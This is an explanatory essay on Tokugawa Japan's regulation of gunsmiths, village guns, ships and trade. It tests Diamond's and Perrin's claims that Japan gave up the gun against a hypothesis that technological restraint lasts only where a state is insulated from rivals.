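# Tokugawa Japan's restriction of firearms and other cases of sustained technological restraint

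## What technological restraint is and why Japan is the usual example

Technological restraint occurs when an actor that could build or use a technology decides to limit it, abandon it or not develop it. The actor is usually a government, but it can also be a company or a village. Historians, and more recently people who work on AI policy, often cite the same few cases: the gun in Tokugawa Japan, the ocean-going fleets of Ming China, the printing press in the Ottoman Empire, and the biological and nuclear weapons programmes that a number of states dropped in the twentieth century. Their interest comes from the objection that a government holding back a powerful technology will lose to one that does not, so restraint can last only where no rival can punish it. Japan is the usual example because it seems to fit this argument well. It had the gun, supposedly turned away from it, and stayed safe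 behind the sea for two centuries.

Because the definition requires both ability and a decision, it excludes many cases in which a technology went unused. Weavers worked without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years before 1733, but nobody had conceived of it and rejected it. The example comes from *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), in which Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collects dozens of delayed and abandoned technologies. English sawmills are harder to classify. For centuries, investors who could have built mechanised mills decided against it because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas reserves the word "restraint" for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely. That is too strict for most historical cases, in which governments set partial limits and often dropped them later.

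### Japan from the civil wars to 1868

In the mid-sixteenth century Japan had no working central government. A shogun was a military ruler who governed in the emperor's name, and his government was called a shogunate. The Ashikaga shogunate, which began in 1336, had lost control of the country well before it ended in 1573, and regional lords called daimyo fought one another for land. The territory each daimyo governed was called a domain.

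The gun arrived in the middle of this. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short history from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the southern island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two of their guns and told a sword maker to copy them. They were matchlocks, muzzle-loading guns in which the trigger lowers a burning cord into a pan of powder. Japanese smiths were soon making them by the thousand.

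Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan late in the sixteenth century, invaded Korea in 1592. The Tokugawa shogunate ruled from 1603 to 1868. Large-scale war inside Japan ended with the siege of Osaka in 1615, apart from one major uprising in 1637 and 1638. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American squadron and demanded that Japan open to foreign ships. China's Ming dynasty, the other standard case, ruled from 1368 to 1644. Its treasure fleets made their last voyage in the 1430s, a century before the first matchlock reached Tanegashima.

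### The popular story

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) gives the version most readers know. By 1600, Diamond writes, Japan owned more and better guns than any other country. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, prized the sword and resented a weapon that let peasants shoot them down. Their government confined gunmaking to a few cities, then required a licence to make a gun, then granted licences only for guns it had ordered itself, and finally cut its orders until Japan had almost no working guns.

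Diamond told the story more freely in a talk, *How to Get Rich*. He said the authorities licensed a hundred gun factories, then fewer, and eventually allowed three factories to make a hundred guns a year, then ten, then three, until Japan had no guns left when Perry came. The last claim is wrong, because matchlocks were still in service in the 1850s. MLIT describes them as the only type of handheld firearm in the country until 1854.

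Other writers disagree about how long the ban lasted. According to one post on Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium (2006), Japan outlawed the gun for a century, and according to another it gave up gun technology for 200 years. Maas lists a firearms ban of 250 years. Each figure probably refers to something different. Most English-language accounts go back to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Tamara Enomoto reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's book as unsupported by the archives.

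### Five kinds of restraint

"Giving up the gun" can mean banning possession, limiting production, not using the weapon in war, ceasing to improve it, or ending a state programme. A society can do any one of these without the others, but the popular story conflates them.

In 1588 Hideyoshi forbade farmers in every province to keep swords, bows, spears or firearms, on the grounds that weapons made rents harder to collect and encouraged uprisings, according to the English text in Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*. He did not intend to disarm Japan. He kept the Portuguese trade that brought in firearms, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450–1770*, and four years after the edict he sent the daimyo's armies into Korea with their matchlocks. Enomoto also cites orders that let farmers keep guns for hunting boar and deer.

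The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clearer example of a limit on production alone than anything in Japan. The main naval powers capped the total tonnage of their battleships, but they modernised the ships they kept and fought with them in the Second World War.

Non-use means keeping weapons but refraining from using them against an opponent. Britain and Germany stockpiled poison gas and continued to develop it during the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Tokugawa Japan had a similar restraint at home. Villagers took guns to protests against their lords and fired them as signals, and the lords generally did not shoot at villagers. Enomoto, drawing on Japanese historians, describes this as an informal agreement between armed parties.

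A country can keep making guns without developing new types. Tokugawa gunsmiths supplied the shogunate throughout the period and kept refining the matchlock, as MLIT notes, but they developed neither the flintlock, which strikes a spark and so needs no burning cord, nor the percussion caps and breech-loading cartridges that followed it in the West. A ban on flintlocks isn't needed to explain this, because a country can stop developing new weapons when nobody is pressing it to continue.

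A government can also end a programme and leave the underlying technology in full use. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft, a case on Maas's list, but kept building nuclear-powered submarines.

These choices expose a state to its enemies to very different degrees. Taking guns away from farmers does not weaken a government's frontier defences and may make it stronger at home. Cutting production, falling behind in design or closing a weapons programme can leave an army weaker than its rivals. Non-use falls in between, because the stockpile is still there and an enemy has to guess whether the promise will hold. Much of the dispute over Perrin is about the number of guns in Japanese villages, but that number is little evidence of whether the sea protected Japan from the consequences of restraint. Judging that requires knowing the military strength of the shogunate and the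 domains.

### Diamond's argument

Diamond's chapter is about how technologies spread, and he uses Japan to ask why a society would discard a useful one. He starts by observing that people have to maintain a technology as well as acquire it, and that every society goes through fads in which it undervalues useful things for a while. If a society has neighbours, its people still see the technology in use and can take it up again, and if they don't, the neighbours conquer them. Without neighbours, the fad can continue until the technology is lost.

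He then applies this to guns, arguing that Japan could reject them only because it was "a populous, isolated island", whereas a European country that did the same "would be promptly overrun by gun-toting neighboring countries". Japan's safety ended in 1853, when Perry's cannon convinced the Japanese that they had to make guns again.

Readers have generalized this passage into the insulation hypothesis, the claim that restraint over a useful technology survives only while the actor is insulated from competitors. An actor is insulated when rivals cannot, for the time being, exploit its restraint. Insulation can come from distance, as the sea provided for Japan, from dominance, when no neighbour is strong enough to take advantage, or from the protection of a stronger ally.

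If isolation protected Japan's restraint, it did so by keeping foreign armies away. Knowledge of guns remained within reach, because Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki through almost the whole Tokugawa period and Japan's own gunsmiths never stopped working. Diamond says in his talk that Japan had no neighbours to threaten it and none from whom to reacquire the gun, but the second claim does not fit this history. "Insulation" is therefore a better word than his "isolation".

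Japan's large population also mattered, since an invader from the sea would have had to subdue a large country. Henry D. Smith II, a historian of Japan, points out that it was large in both area and population by European standards, and small only compared with China.

A further difficulty with the island explanation is that Japan was also an island in 1560, when its lords were buying guns as fast as they could. A daimyo's competitors were other daimyo, a few days' march away. After 1603, one family came to dominate the rest. The sea insulated Tokugawa Japan from foreign rivals and the shogunate's supremacy limited competition at home, but Diamond's sentence mentions only the sea.

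Diamond states the European half of his argument confidently but gives little evidence for it. He says that some European rulers despised guns and tried to restrict them, and in the talk he says that such a prince was either conquered by a neighbouring prince or hurriedly rearmed. He names neither prince. His best evidence for this mechanism comes from New Zealand. One Maori tribe, the Ngapuhi, acquired muskets from European traders around 1818, and over the next fifteen years tribes without muskets either obtained them or fell to tribes that had them. By 1833 every surviving tribe had muskets. This shows how quickly competition can spread a weapon among neighbours, but the defeated tribes had not renounced muskets. The case is therefore direct evidence about the danger of acquiring a weapon late, and only indirect evidence about the danger of choosing to restrict it.

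### Selection against restraint

In a hypothetical region, three neighbouring states, North, Middle and South, each have 10,000 men with guns. Middle decides that guns do more harm than good and melts its own down. For a few years it benefits from lower taxes and fewer armed rebels. But North now faces no guns on that border, and sooner or later one of its rulers notices. North conquers Middle and uses the combined revenue to field 20,000 gunmen. South, which has changed nothing, is now outnumbered two to one, so it arms further or looks for an ally. Two states remain, North more heavily armed than before and South under pressure to follow, and neither practises restraint.

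The policy of restraint in the example disappeared along with the state that held it, without anyone having to be argued out of it. This is selection against restraint, in which actors that forgo an advantage lose ground to, or are replaced by, actors that do not.

The best-known literary version of the idea is Andrew Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes*. In the passage he reposted in 2013, a group of tribes live within reach of each other and all but one choose peace. Each threatened tribe is destroyed, absorbed, driven off to some poor and inaccessible place, or forced to copy the aggressor's methods in order to resist. Schmookler concludes that power spreads through the system in every case, and that one ambitious tribe is enough to start the process. Economists have since formally modeled the rivalry between rulers, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe has built a wider theory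 of technological change on the same kind of competition.

However, the tribe that flees is an exception in the parable. It keeps its peaceful ways because it is insulated from the other tribes, but it has to live on land nobody wants.

Middle's story also changes under different assumptions. A mountain range on the border would protect it. A promise from South to fight for Middle might too, and South has good reason to make one because it does not want a North twice the size next door. Guns might turn out to be of little use in Middle's marshes, so that Middle lost little by giving them up. Or all three states might disarm together and inspect one another's arsenals. The first three cases would not count against the hypothesis, because the mountains and the promise insulate Middle, and the marshes make the technology not useful. A joint agreement would count against it if it held for decades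 between states within easy reach of each other.

### What would count for and against the hypothesis

According to the insulation hypothesis, technological restraint can last only in insulated states. It does not predict that all insulated states will show restraint, so a heavily armed island would not contradict it. Supporting evidence would include exposed states that gave up a useful technology and soon suffered for it or reversed course, and insulated states whose restraint collapsed when they lost their protection. Japan after 1853 appears to be an example of the latter.

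The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be a state that went without a weapon that would have helped it for decades after giving it up, and did so without suffering for it, despite having hostile and better-armed neighbours, no protector and no natural barrier. One solid case would refute the hypothesis as stated, and several would suggest that selection is much weaker than it appears in the three-state example, perhaps because conquest takes many resources and neighbours often have other things to do.

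It is easy to protect the hypothesis unfairly from such cases by claiming afterward that any disarmed state that survived must have been insulated, or that the weapon was useless. To avoid this, one has to decide whether the actor was insulated and whether the technology was useful before looking at the outcome. The date when insulation ended also matters. Diamond has Japan's safety ending with Perry in 1853, and on that dating restraint collapsed almost at once, as the hypothesis predicts. Smith identifies Russia as the first great outside threat to early modern Japan, and places it in the eighteenth century. If insulation was already failing then, Japan's old-fashioned armament lasted another half century or more, and the case fits the hypothesis much less well.

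The surviving record is also skewed. Maas argues that historians undercount restraint because weapons nobody built leave few traces and later readers assume they would never have worked. Failed restraint is undercounted too, since a ruler who banned a weapon and reversed the ban within a year would leave just as little evidence. Neither bias can be measured, which is a reason to rely more on a few well-documented cases than on a long list.

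The Japanese case is documented, but it counts as evidence only if the Tokugawa shogunate really did restrain itself in a way that a foreign enemy could have exploited. That depends first on what its rules on guns, ships and trade ordered.

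## Tokugawa rules on guns, ships and foreign trade

When the Tokugawa took power in 1603, Japanese smiths had been making matchlocks for about sixty years, and every large army in the country relied on them. The usual date for the gun's arrival, 1543, comes from the *Teppōki*, a chronicle that the ruling family of Tanegashima commissioned in 1606 to honour the lord who bought the first two. The family had an obvious interest in the story, and European chronicles point to 1542, as Lauro (2012) notes in *Displaying Authority*, a thesis on guns in Tokugawa ceremony. The Nippon Foundation describes an open debate over whether the weapons came from Europe or Malacca, and whether the people carrying them were Portuguese, Chinese or Japanese pirates. Some evidence points to pirates. Murase (村瀬), in *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, a student's study of the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, cites a Korean court record from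 1544 in which a Chinese ship with some ninety people aboard fired on Korean boats and killed two men. Korean officials worried that such crews would teach gunnery to the Japanese.

Before the matchlock reached Japan, the Ashikaga shoguns received simple handguns of a type common in China and Okinawa, and fighters used them in the 1520s, according to *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García's (2026) survey of firearms under the Tokugawa. These guns were probably better at frightening people than hitting them. Matchlocks were more accurate, and smiths were soon copying them at Sakai, a merchant port near Osaka, at Negoro, a temple whose monks fought as gunners, and at Kunitomo, an inland village of blacksmiths. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* puts Kunitomo's workforce at more than 1,000 at its peak. The earliest firm evidence Murase finds of gunmaking there is a letter from between 1553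 and 1555 that mentions a Kunitomo gun as a gift, though village tradition holds that Kunitomo was making guns by 1544.

Gunners made up roughly 30 per cent of the forces that Hideyoshi sent to Korea in the 1590s. Some lords had a higher proportion. In Galindo García's figures, the Date family, lords of Sendai in the north, had 100 gunners in a force of 250 in 1592 and 1,200 in a force of about 2,700 in 1600. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, therefore had to govern lords who could each field hundreds of gunners, and he began by regulating the gunmakers.

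### The gunsmiths of Kunitomo

According to Galindo García, in 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised place for making guns and gunpowder, which in practice meant nearby Kunitomo. It barred the smiths from travelling to other provinces, teaching their methods to outsiders or selling a gun without first reporting to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. Ieyasu later appointed a gun magistrate, the *teppō bugyō*, to enforce the rules and keep the smiths in the village. He also paid them stipends so they would not need to look for other buyers. Around 1625 Kunitomo had four master families and forty ordinary ones. By 1632 other magistrates were controlling powder and ammunition in the same way.

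In the early years, these controls fit better with Ieyasu wanting a large supply of guns for himself. A letter dated 1608 mentions the ban on working in other provinces and also orders the smiths home to finish his guns quickly. He still had a war to fight against Hideyoshi's heir, and when it came, at Osaka in 1614 and 1615, Kunitomo smiths repaired guns in his siege lines. The controls can look like a plan to deprive the country of guns, which is how Perrin read them, and *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post that follows his account closely, describes the shogun paying gunsmiths to do nothing.

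Murase doubts that the letter is genuine. It survives only as a copy in a file that two Kunitomo elders gave to the neighbouring lord of Hikone in 1812, during a quarrel over who could take his orders for heavy guns. It also guarantees four leading families a position they did not hold until 1633. This doesn't disprove the 1607 order, but it means that some of the detail about early control comes from families with a monopoly to defend. The shogunate's court eventually ruled against the elders, finding that they had lived off their privileges and let the village decline.

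The stipends came to 174 koku a year (a koku, about 180 litres of rice, was the standard measure of income), of which the village heads kept 90. Around 1615 the smiths asked for orders, and their leaders offered to give up the stipends in return. The shogunate agreed to order guns worth 580 koku a year instead. After that Kunitomo depended on orders and suffered when they shrank.

### What a lord could buy

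Daimyo appear as the main customers of Sakai's gunsmiths in *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 藪田, 2023), a study of the city's cutlers and gunsmiths based partly on the papers of one gunmaking house. In 1708, for example, a lord's retainer ordered 85 guns, 40 of them new. In 1842 Sakai's nineteen gunmaking houses listed 239 lords as customers. The Sakai records contradict Galindo García's conclusion from the Nagahama rules that the daimyo could not hope to acquire guns at home or abroad. The blog post quotes the same conclusion from Alexander Astroth, who has defended Perrin's view that government policy ended Japanese gunmaking.

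So Nagahama was either never the only place where smiths could legally make guns, or was so only briefly. The shogunate mainly required Sakai's gunsmiths to report their business. Under rules that the smiths signed in 1696, a shop had to tell the Sakai magistrate at once about any order for a gun firing balls of 38 grams or more, and had to report smaller guns once a month. At the end of each year the guild's elders sent the Osaka magistrate a ledger of orders, shop sales and repairs.

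In 1743 the shogun's warden at Osaka castle heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns from two Sakai smiths. His officials questioned both men and found that the lord wanted 250 old guns repaired. Even so, the smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of more than 50 guns after that.

A daimyo could therefore rearm, but hardly without the shogunate finding out. This was a much weaker restraint than a ban, because a government that monitors purchases can allow more of them whenever it feels threatened, provided there are still gunsmiths to fill the orders. Production figures matter for judging whether there were.

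### How many guns the smiths made

Sakai produced about 500 guns a year around 1700. Galindo García gives this figure in one paragraph but fewer than fifty in the next, and for both cites the same page by Takehisa Udagawa, a leading historian of Japanese gunnery. Yabuta, who works from the city's own register of orders for 1652 to 1694, finds that the total dropped below 500 in the Genroku era, which began in 1688. Sakai then had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths, so 500 guns meant five to seven a year for each of them, which Yabuta considers a wretched level of business. Fifty guns would have been less than one each.

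The register is also imperfect, because it counts orders and does not separate new guns from repairs. Galindo García's figure of 3,883 guns "made" at Sakai in 1653 is probably based on the same register, so it likely overstates output.

The figures for Nagahama are worse. In Perrin's version, as the blog post gives it, the shogunate had a standing order in 1673 for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, and later reduced it to 35 and 250. Galindo García, citing the historian Arima, gives almost the same numbers as totals: 53 large and 334 small guns from 1625 to 1673, then 34 and 250 from 1706 to 1714. The totals make no sense, because they imply that production rose from about eight guns a year to more than thirty, in a passage meant to illustrate its decline.

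Orders and prices also suggest that Kunitomo made more than eight guns a year. Murase records a single order for 100 guns in 1633, and orders worth 501 ryō, the standard gold coin, in 1672. At eight guns a year, each gun ordered in 1672 would have cost the shogunate some 60 ryō, yet in 1751 nine Sakai smiths repaired 150 guns for 108 ryō, about 0.7 ryō each. If the 1672 orders were for 334 small guns, each cost 1.5 ryō, a believable price for a new weapon even allowing for price changes between 1672 and 1751.

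The alternate-year version is therefore more reliable. It implies that the shogunate bought just under 200 guns a year at Kunitomo around 1673 and about 140 a year later on. These were one customer's purchases in one village and do not represent Japan's whole output. Galindo García adds up the supposed totals to get 671 guns in ninety years for about a million potential owners, but that comparison is also invalid.

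| Place and date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai, 1620s | about 290 a year | guns the smiths could make |
| Sakai, 1653 | 3,883 | probably orders, including repairs |
| Sakai, 1657 | 2,483 | probably orders, including repairs |
| Kunitomo, about 1673 | just under 200 a year | average of the shogunate's standing order |
| Sakai, 1690s | under 500 a year | orders, including repairs |
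| Kunitomo, most of the 1700s | about 140 a year | average of the shogunate's standing order |
| Sakai, 1861–1863 | over 1,500 | orders |

Sakai's gun business grew enormously during the first fifty years of Tokugawa rule, even allowing for the repairs included in the count, although the shogunate was supposedly suppressing it. Business fell steeply after the 1660s, when the country had long been at peace and the rules on village guns were tightening. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Sakai smiths lived mainly on repairs. A surviving guild record covers sixteen of the years between 1708 and 1742 and lists new guns in only four of them, 40 or 50 at a time.

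Business then recovered. The Inoue house, whose papers Yabuta uses, took orders for about 30 new guns a year in the 1750s and more than 200 a year by the early 1840s. The decline was long but temporary, not the one-way path to almost no guns that Diamond and Perrin describe.

### Licences for village guns

A separate set of rules applied to farmers and hunters. In 1610, Enomoto writes, the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that did. It banned village guns around Edo in 1645, and similar measures applied in a few other provinces from the 1630s on. Officials were worried about bandits and, above all, the many samurai left without masters when the wars ended.

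In 1657 the shogunate limited the use of guns in the Kantō, the plain around Edo, to hunting in mountain areas and protecting crops from boar and deer. In 1661 it told the region's lords and magistrates to license hunters and confiscate all other guns. It repeated the order in 1675, which suggests that many of them had done little to enforce it.

Tsunayoshi, the fifth shogun, extended these rules to the whole country. In 1685 he forbade anyone to fire a gun without the local lord's permission, and two years later he created a commissioner to track down unregistered guns in the Kantō. The measures were part of his "laws of compassion", which also protected dogs and other animals, and the penalties ranged from banishment to death. Hunters owned their guns and carried licences, but a farmer's gun officially belonged to the lord, who lent it for a season or a year with a wooden tag as the permit.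 The farmer was supposed to load it only with powder, to scare animals away. Villages kept track of the permits and paid for repairs.

His successors relaxed much of this. By 1722 the shogunate was again encouraging farmers to use live ammunition, and it let the Kunitomo smiths take private orders from 1731. The Sakai smiths got permission in 1746 to make guns for farmers and hunters, probably to help a struggling trade.

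These edicts took no guns from the lords, and farmers now depended on their lords for any gun they needed. The shogunate also required lords to hold weapons for its use. Enomoto notes that in 1633 the lord of the small domain of Mibu had to keep 80 guns ready to supply in case of war.

### Ships, ports and the road to Edo

The shogunate worried most about lords in the west. The Shimazu of Satsuma and the Mōri of Chōshū had been Ieyasu's enemies and had grown rich on trade with the Asian mainland. Galindo García dates the first limits on building ocean-going ships to 1605. In 1635 the shogunate revised its code for the daimyo and banned ships that could carry more than 500 koku, or about 75 tonnes, of rice. It exempted merchant ships three years later, but the daimyo still could not build large warships.

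The shogunate closed the ports in stages. By 1614 Dutch and English ships could anchor only at Hirado, a small island in the far west, and the Portuguese only at Nagasaki. The English left in 1623 because the trade was unprofitable, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish the next year. In 1635 it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, in which many rebels were Christian, it expelled the Portuguese and ended the trade between Nagasaki and Macao. From 1641 the Dutch lived on Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and Chinese merchants had to keep to their own part of the port. Trade also continued with Korea, the Ryukyu kingdom in today's Okinawa, and the Ainu in the north.

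These edicts did much to protect the shogunate from its own vassals. A western lord could no longer buy foreign guns in quantity or seek an ally overseas, and the matchlock had first entered Japan through a local lord's dealings with foreign traders. It is less clear that the edicts helped keep out a foreign army. Rules about where ships could anchor worked on merchants because they wanted to come back, but would not have stopped a fleet, and the limit on large ships would have made it hard for Japan to fight one at sea. Besides its distance and size, Japan relied on no foreign power trying to conquer it, which the shogunate could influence only a little, by avoiding quarrels.

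The shogunate also kept the daimyo from arming by making them spend their money on other things. From 1635 every daimyo had to spend alternate years in Edo under a system called *sankin kōtai* (alternate attendance), while his wife and heir lived there permanently, in effect as hostages. He had to pay for residences in Edo and for journeys with a retinue that suited his rank, on top of the stipends that up to 90 per cent of his vassals lived on. Lauro stresses that the lords competed to have the most splendid processions, which must have made the journeys more expensive. The shogunate limited the size of the processions, partly to keep large armed parties out of Edo. Under the rules of 1721, a lord with 200,000 koku could bring 15 to 20 horsemen, 120 to 130 men on foot and up to 300 attendants.

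The processions also carried guns, usually in a party at the front. Other travellers had to pass checkpoints on the five main roads to the capital. Galindo García counts 53 of these checkpoints, where guards looked for guns entering and women leaving, in case a lord was smuggling out his hostage relatives before a revolt.

### Evasion

Johannes van Overmeer Fischer, a Dutchman who worked at Dejima in the 1820s, thought Japanese laws were "so severe that they cannot be applied to the letter". Insisting on full obedience would have insulted the lords, whose authority inside their own domains the shogun had promised to respect. He let them decide how far to carry out his edicts as long as they submitted outwardly and avoided public disorder, and some made only a token effort.

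The rules created a black market in the villages. Farmers needed guns against animals, but permission for a new or replacement weapon came slowly or not at all, so they bought what officials called *kakushi teppō*, hidden guns. The shogunate issued a string of edicts between 1805 and 1839 to uncover these weapons, and its inspectors usually promised not to punish owners who registered them.

The shogunate could act quickly when a type of gun was new and rare. Kunitomo Ikkansai, a smith from the village of Kunitomo, built an air gun in 1819 after repairing a Dutch one that belonged to the shogun's household. Murase reports that the lord who ordered it wanted it kept secret because he expected the shogunate to ban such a weapon if it found out. The shogunate banned air guns in 1820. Ikkansai had made 14 of them by the time he went home.

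The Date clan of Sendai, which had fielded 1,200 gunners in 1600, evaded the shogunate's controls on gunmaking. According to MLIT, at some point after the controls began, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade, although the smiths there were under orders not to teach outsiders. He then set up a hidden gun works in his own territory, which was still producing weapons in the nineteenth century.

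## Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) claims that by the nineteenth century Japan had gone almost without firearms for most of two centuries. The hidden works at Sendai was still operating then. Most of Perrin's critics are historians of Japan, and they deny both that guns nearly disappeared and that anyone decided they should.

### Perrin's argument

Perrin served in the Korean War. When the American-led army advanced to the Chinese border, he learned that a Japanese army had reached it in the 1590s with guns, then the most advanced weapon available. This did not fit the American image of samurai armed with two swords. According to the Nippon Foundation, this puzzle led to his book, which came out almost thirty years later.

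According to Perrin, when Japan invaded Korea it had more and better handguns and more skilled gunners than any European country, and lagged only in artillery. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review in the alumni magazine of Perrin's college, dates the start of Japan's turn away from guns to 1603, while Kirkus Reviews (1979) places the turn after 1637. Kirkus Reviews describes a government that patiently got rid of guns by centralising gunmaking and then ordering fewer and fewer, without ever officially outlawing them. Perrin did not say that the shogunate banned guns, so later retellings that describe bans of 100, 200 or 250 years go further than he did.

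Noel Perrin gave several reasons why Japan turned away from guns. Japan had a very large warrior class trained for life in the sword, spear and bow, and a farmer with a few weeks' training could now shoot them dead. The sword had a prestige that guns lacked, and the Japanese found swordplay beautiful and the postures of shooting ungainly. Foreigners thought Japan too strong to invade, so it could do without guns. Guns had also arrived with Christianity and Western commerce, which many Japanese despised.

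As Perrin acknowledged, European nobles complained about guns in similar terms, but their complaints had no effect. Contempt for the weapon therefore cannot explain why Japan was different. The remaining explanations are the size of the warrior class and the absence of a foreign enemy, and the second is an early form of the insulation hypothesis.

Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind. He admitted that Japan was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma, but he wanted to refute the belief that a technology cannot be controlled once it is invented. Progress, he wrote, "is something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, in an American magazine, reviewed the book alongside a collection of essays on nuclear war and advised readers to start with Perrin, for hope. Watt, however, doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country during a long peace could establish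 anything general about technology.

### Peace as the explanation

Conrad Totman, a leading historian of the Tokugawa period, made a similar objection in his review of the book. "Guns went out of style because war ended," he wrote, as quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Once the samurai stopped fighting each other and settled in castle towns, guns were a clumsy and expensive way to keep order. Peter Lorge, who writes on the history of Asian warfare, calls Perrin's view simply wrong and says that peace made the gunpowder revolution in Japan irrelevant.

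If peace had already made guns redundant, the Japanese lost little by giving them up, and their example is poor evidence that rulers can renounce a weapon they still need. Astroth, however, denies that peace was the cause.

The blog post defends Perrin differently. It argues that it would be perfectly fine if nuclear weapons went out of style, and that Tokugawa Japan was so nearly sealed off that its warring houses resemble the warring powers of a whole planet. The comparison is good, but Perrin would not have liked its implication. The houses stopped fighting because one of them had defeated the rest and kept their wives and heirs in its capital, so by analogy the nuclear powers would disarm after one of them had conquered the others.

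Totman's review also shares a mistake with Perrin when it describes the Japanese public as "rendered defenseless". Most of the research on village guns came later, beginning in the 1980s with the historian Manabu Tsukamoto and continuing with Hisashi Fujiki and Kōichi Takei.

### The guns in the villages

SamuraiWiki (2012), an online reference work, gives the usual estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any one time. Japan had roughly 30 million people in the eighteenth century, so that is about one gun for every 150 to 200 people. But the estimate is based on the number of samurai, so it may miss most of the guns villagers held, and the true figure could be far higher.

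Local counts suggest that villagers still had many guns under Tokugawa rule. Enomoto, drawing on Fujiki and Takei, cites a survey by the lord of Kumamoto in southern Japan. It found 1,630 guns among villagers in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, and covered only some of the main parts of his domain. On Shiiba mountain, also in the south, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and by 1836 the number of guns had risen to 586. In the large domain of Kishū, south of Osaka, villagers held nearly 7,000 licensed guns.

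The most quoted comparison comes from Matsumoto, in the mountains of central Japan, where villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687 and the domain's warriors had only 200. A breakdown of what seems to be the same survey lists 1,040 village guns, of which officials confiscated 500. The shogun Tsunayoshi tightened gun control around Edo that year, and the confiscations show that his rules had some effect. Even so, the villagers kept 540 guns, more than twice as many as the warriors had.

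Guns were still plentiful at the end of the Tokugawa period. In 1839, when shogunal inspectors were due at Sanbagawa, a mountain village north-west of Edo, local officials counted 94 guns there and found six more in a recount. Across the Kantō, inspectors in those years found unregistered guns in 498 villages, most of them in the hills.

Perrin could cite a contrary account by an American naval officer, John Rodgers, who landed on Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders hardly knew how to use a firearm. But Rodgers was a foreigner on a short visit and probably could not have known what people kept in their houses. Perrin's own material also shows that Japan had not given up the gun. After 1868, the new imperial government found thousands of old matchlocks in storehouses, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai.

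### What the sword hunt took

People who trace Japanese gun control back for centuries usually start with Hideyoshi's 1588 edict, known as the sword hunt. Its first article lists firearms among the weapons that farmers must hand over. The second, as Enomoto points out, mentions only swords and short swords, and officials seem to have followed it. In Kaga province they collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and recorded no guns. A 1590 list from the Senboku district includes 250 swords, 2,730 short swords, 78 bows and 26 guns.

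David Howell, a historian of rural Japan, remarks in passing in *Making Sense of Senseless Violence in Early Meiji Japan* that the hunts did not extend to short swords or guns. This goes a little too far, since the two lists flatly contradict it for short swords and marginally for guns. The small number of guns could also mean that these villages owned few or hid them well, but later confiscations around Edo make hiding, or a lack of thorough searches, the likelier explanation.

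Fujiki and Takei argue that the edict was mainly about status. Hideyoshi wanted people to be able to tell warriors from farmers by the pair of swords at a warrior's belt. In three areas near his own castle he forbade people to fire guns but let them keep the weapons. Lords applied the rules as they liked. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and fined those who did not. In 1619 the lord of Akita, in the north, forbade commoners to wear unusually long short swords, red scabbards, certain hairstyles and a kind of drooping moustache, all fashions popular with outlaws. Rules like these governed what people could display in public, so they had little bearing on guns kept in farmhouses.

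### The Shimabara revolt

The main exception to the Tokugawa peace began late in 1637, when some 14,000 villagers in Shimabara and on the nearby Amakusa islands, in western Kyushu, rose against their lords. The shogunate assembled about 120,000 men with cannon and still had trouble defeating them. Fujiki suggests this was partly because people who regularly shot at boar and deer were good marksmen. By the end, most of the rebels and their families, an estimated 37,000 people, were dead.

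There cannot have been many survivors of the revolt in Amakusa, but the lord of Karatsu, who ruled the area, took 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from them. The shogunate then dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his replacement returned the weapons as soon as he took office in 1639.

Perrin says guns vanished from Japanese life just after this revolt. But a government bent on abolishing them would hardly have let its own appointee rearm a district that had just fought it to a standstill. The lord of Kumamoto, just across the bay, did not disarm his villagers either. He surveyed guns there in 1634, before the revolt, and in 1641, after it. The second survey found a third more, though some of the increase may come from better counting.

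### Farm tools and family treasures

Villagers kept guns mainly to protect crops. In a 2009 article that SamuraiWiki summarises, Howell argues that for most of the period rural people and officials thought of them as farm equipment. Officials licensed identical matchlocks in three categories, for hunting, for scaring animals and for self-defence, and a gun kept its category when a son inherited it. They very rarely issued licences for self-defence, and only 14 of the 540 guns that Matsumoto's villagers kept were in that category.

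The villages did most of the checking. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His neighbours thought him selfish, so they refused and gave the gun to someone they trusted. Other villagers sealed up a gun that nobody was using.

From about the 1840s, as gangs of landless men and masterless samurai troubled the countryside, villagers and officials began to treat guns as weapons again. The authorities organized patrols of villagers who could shoot, and in 1864 they used such squads to help put down a rebellion. They could do this quickly because the countryside already had guns and people who knew how to use them.

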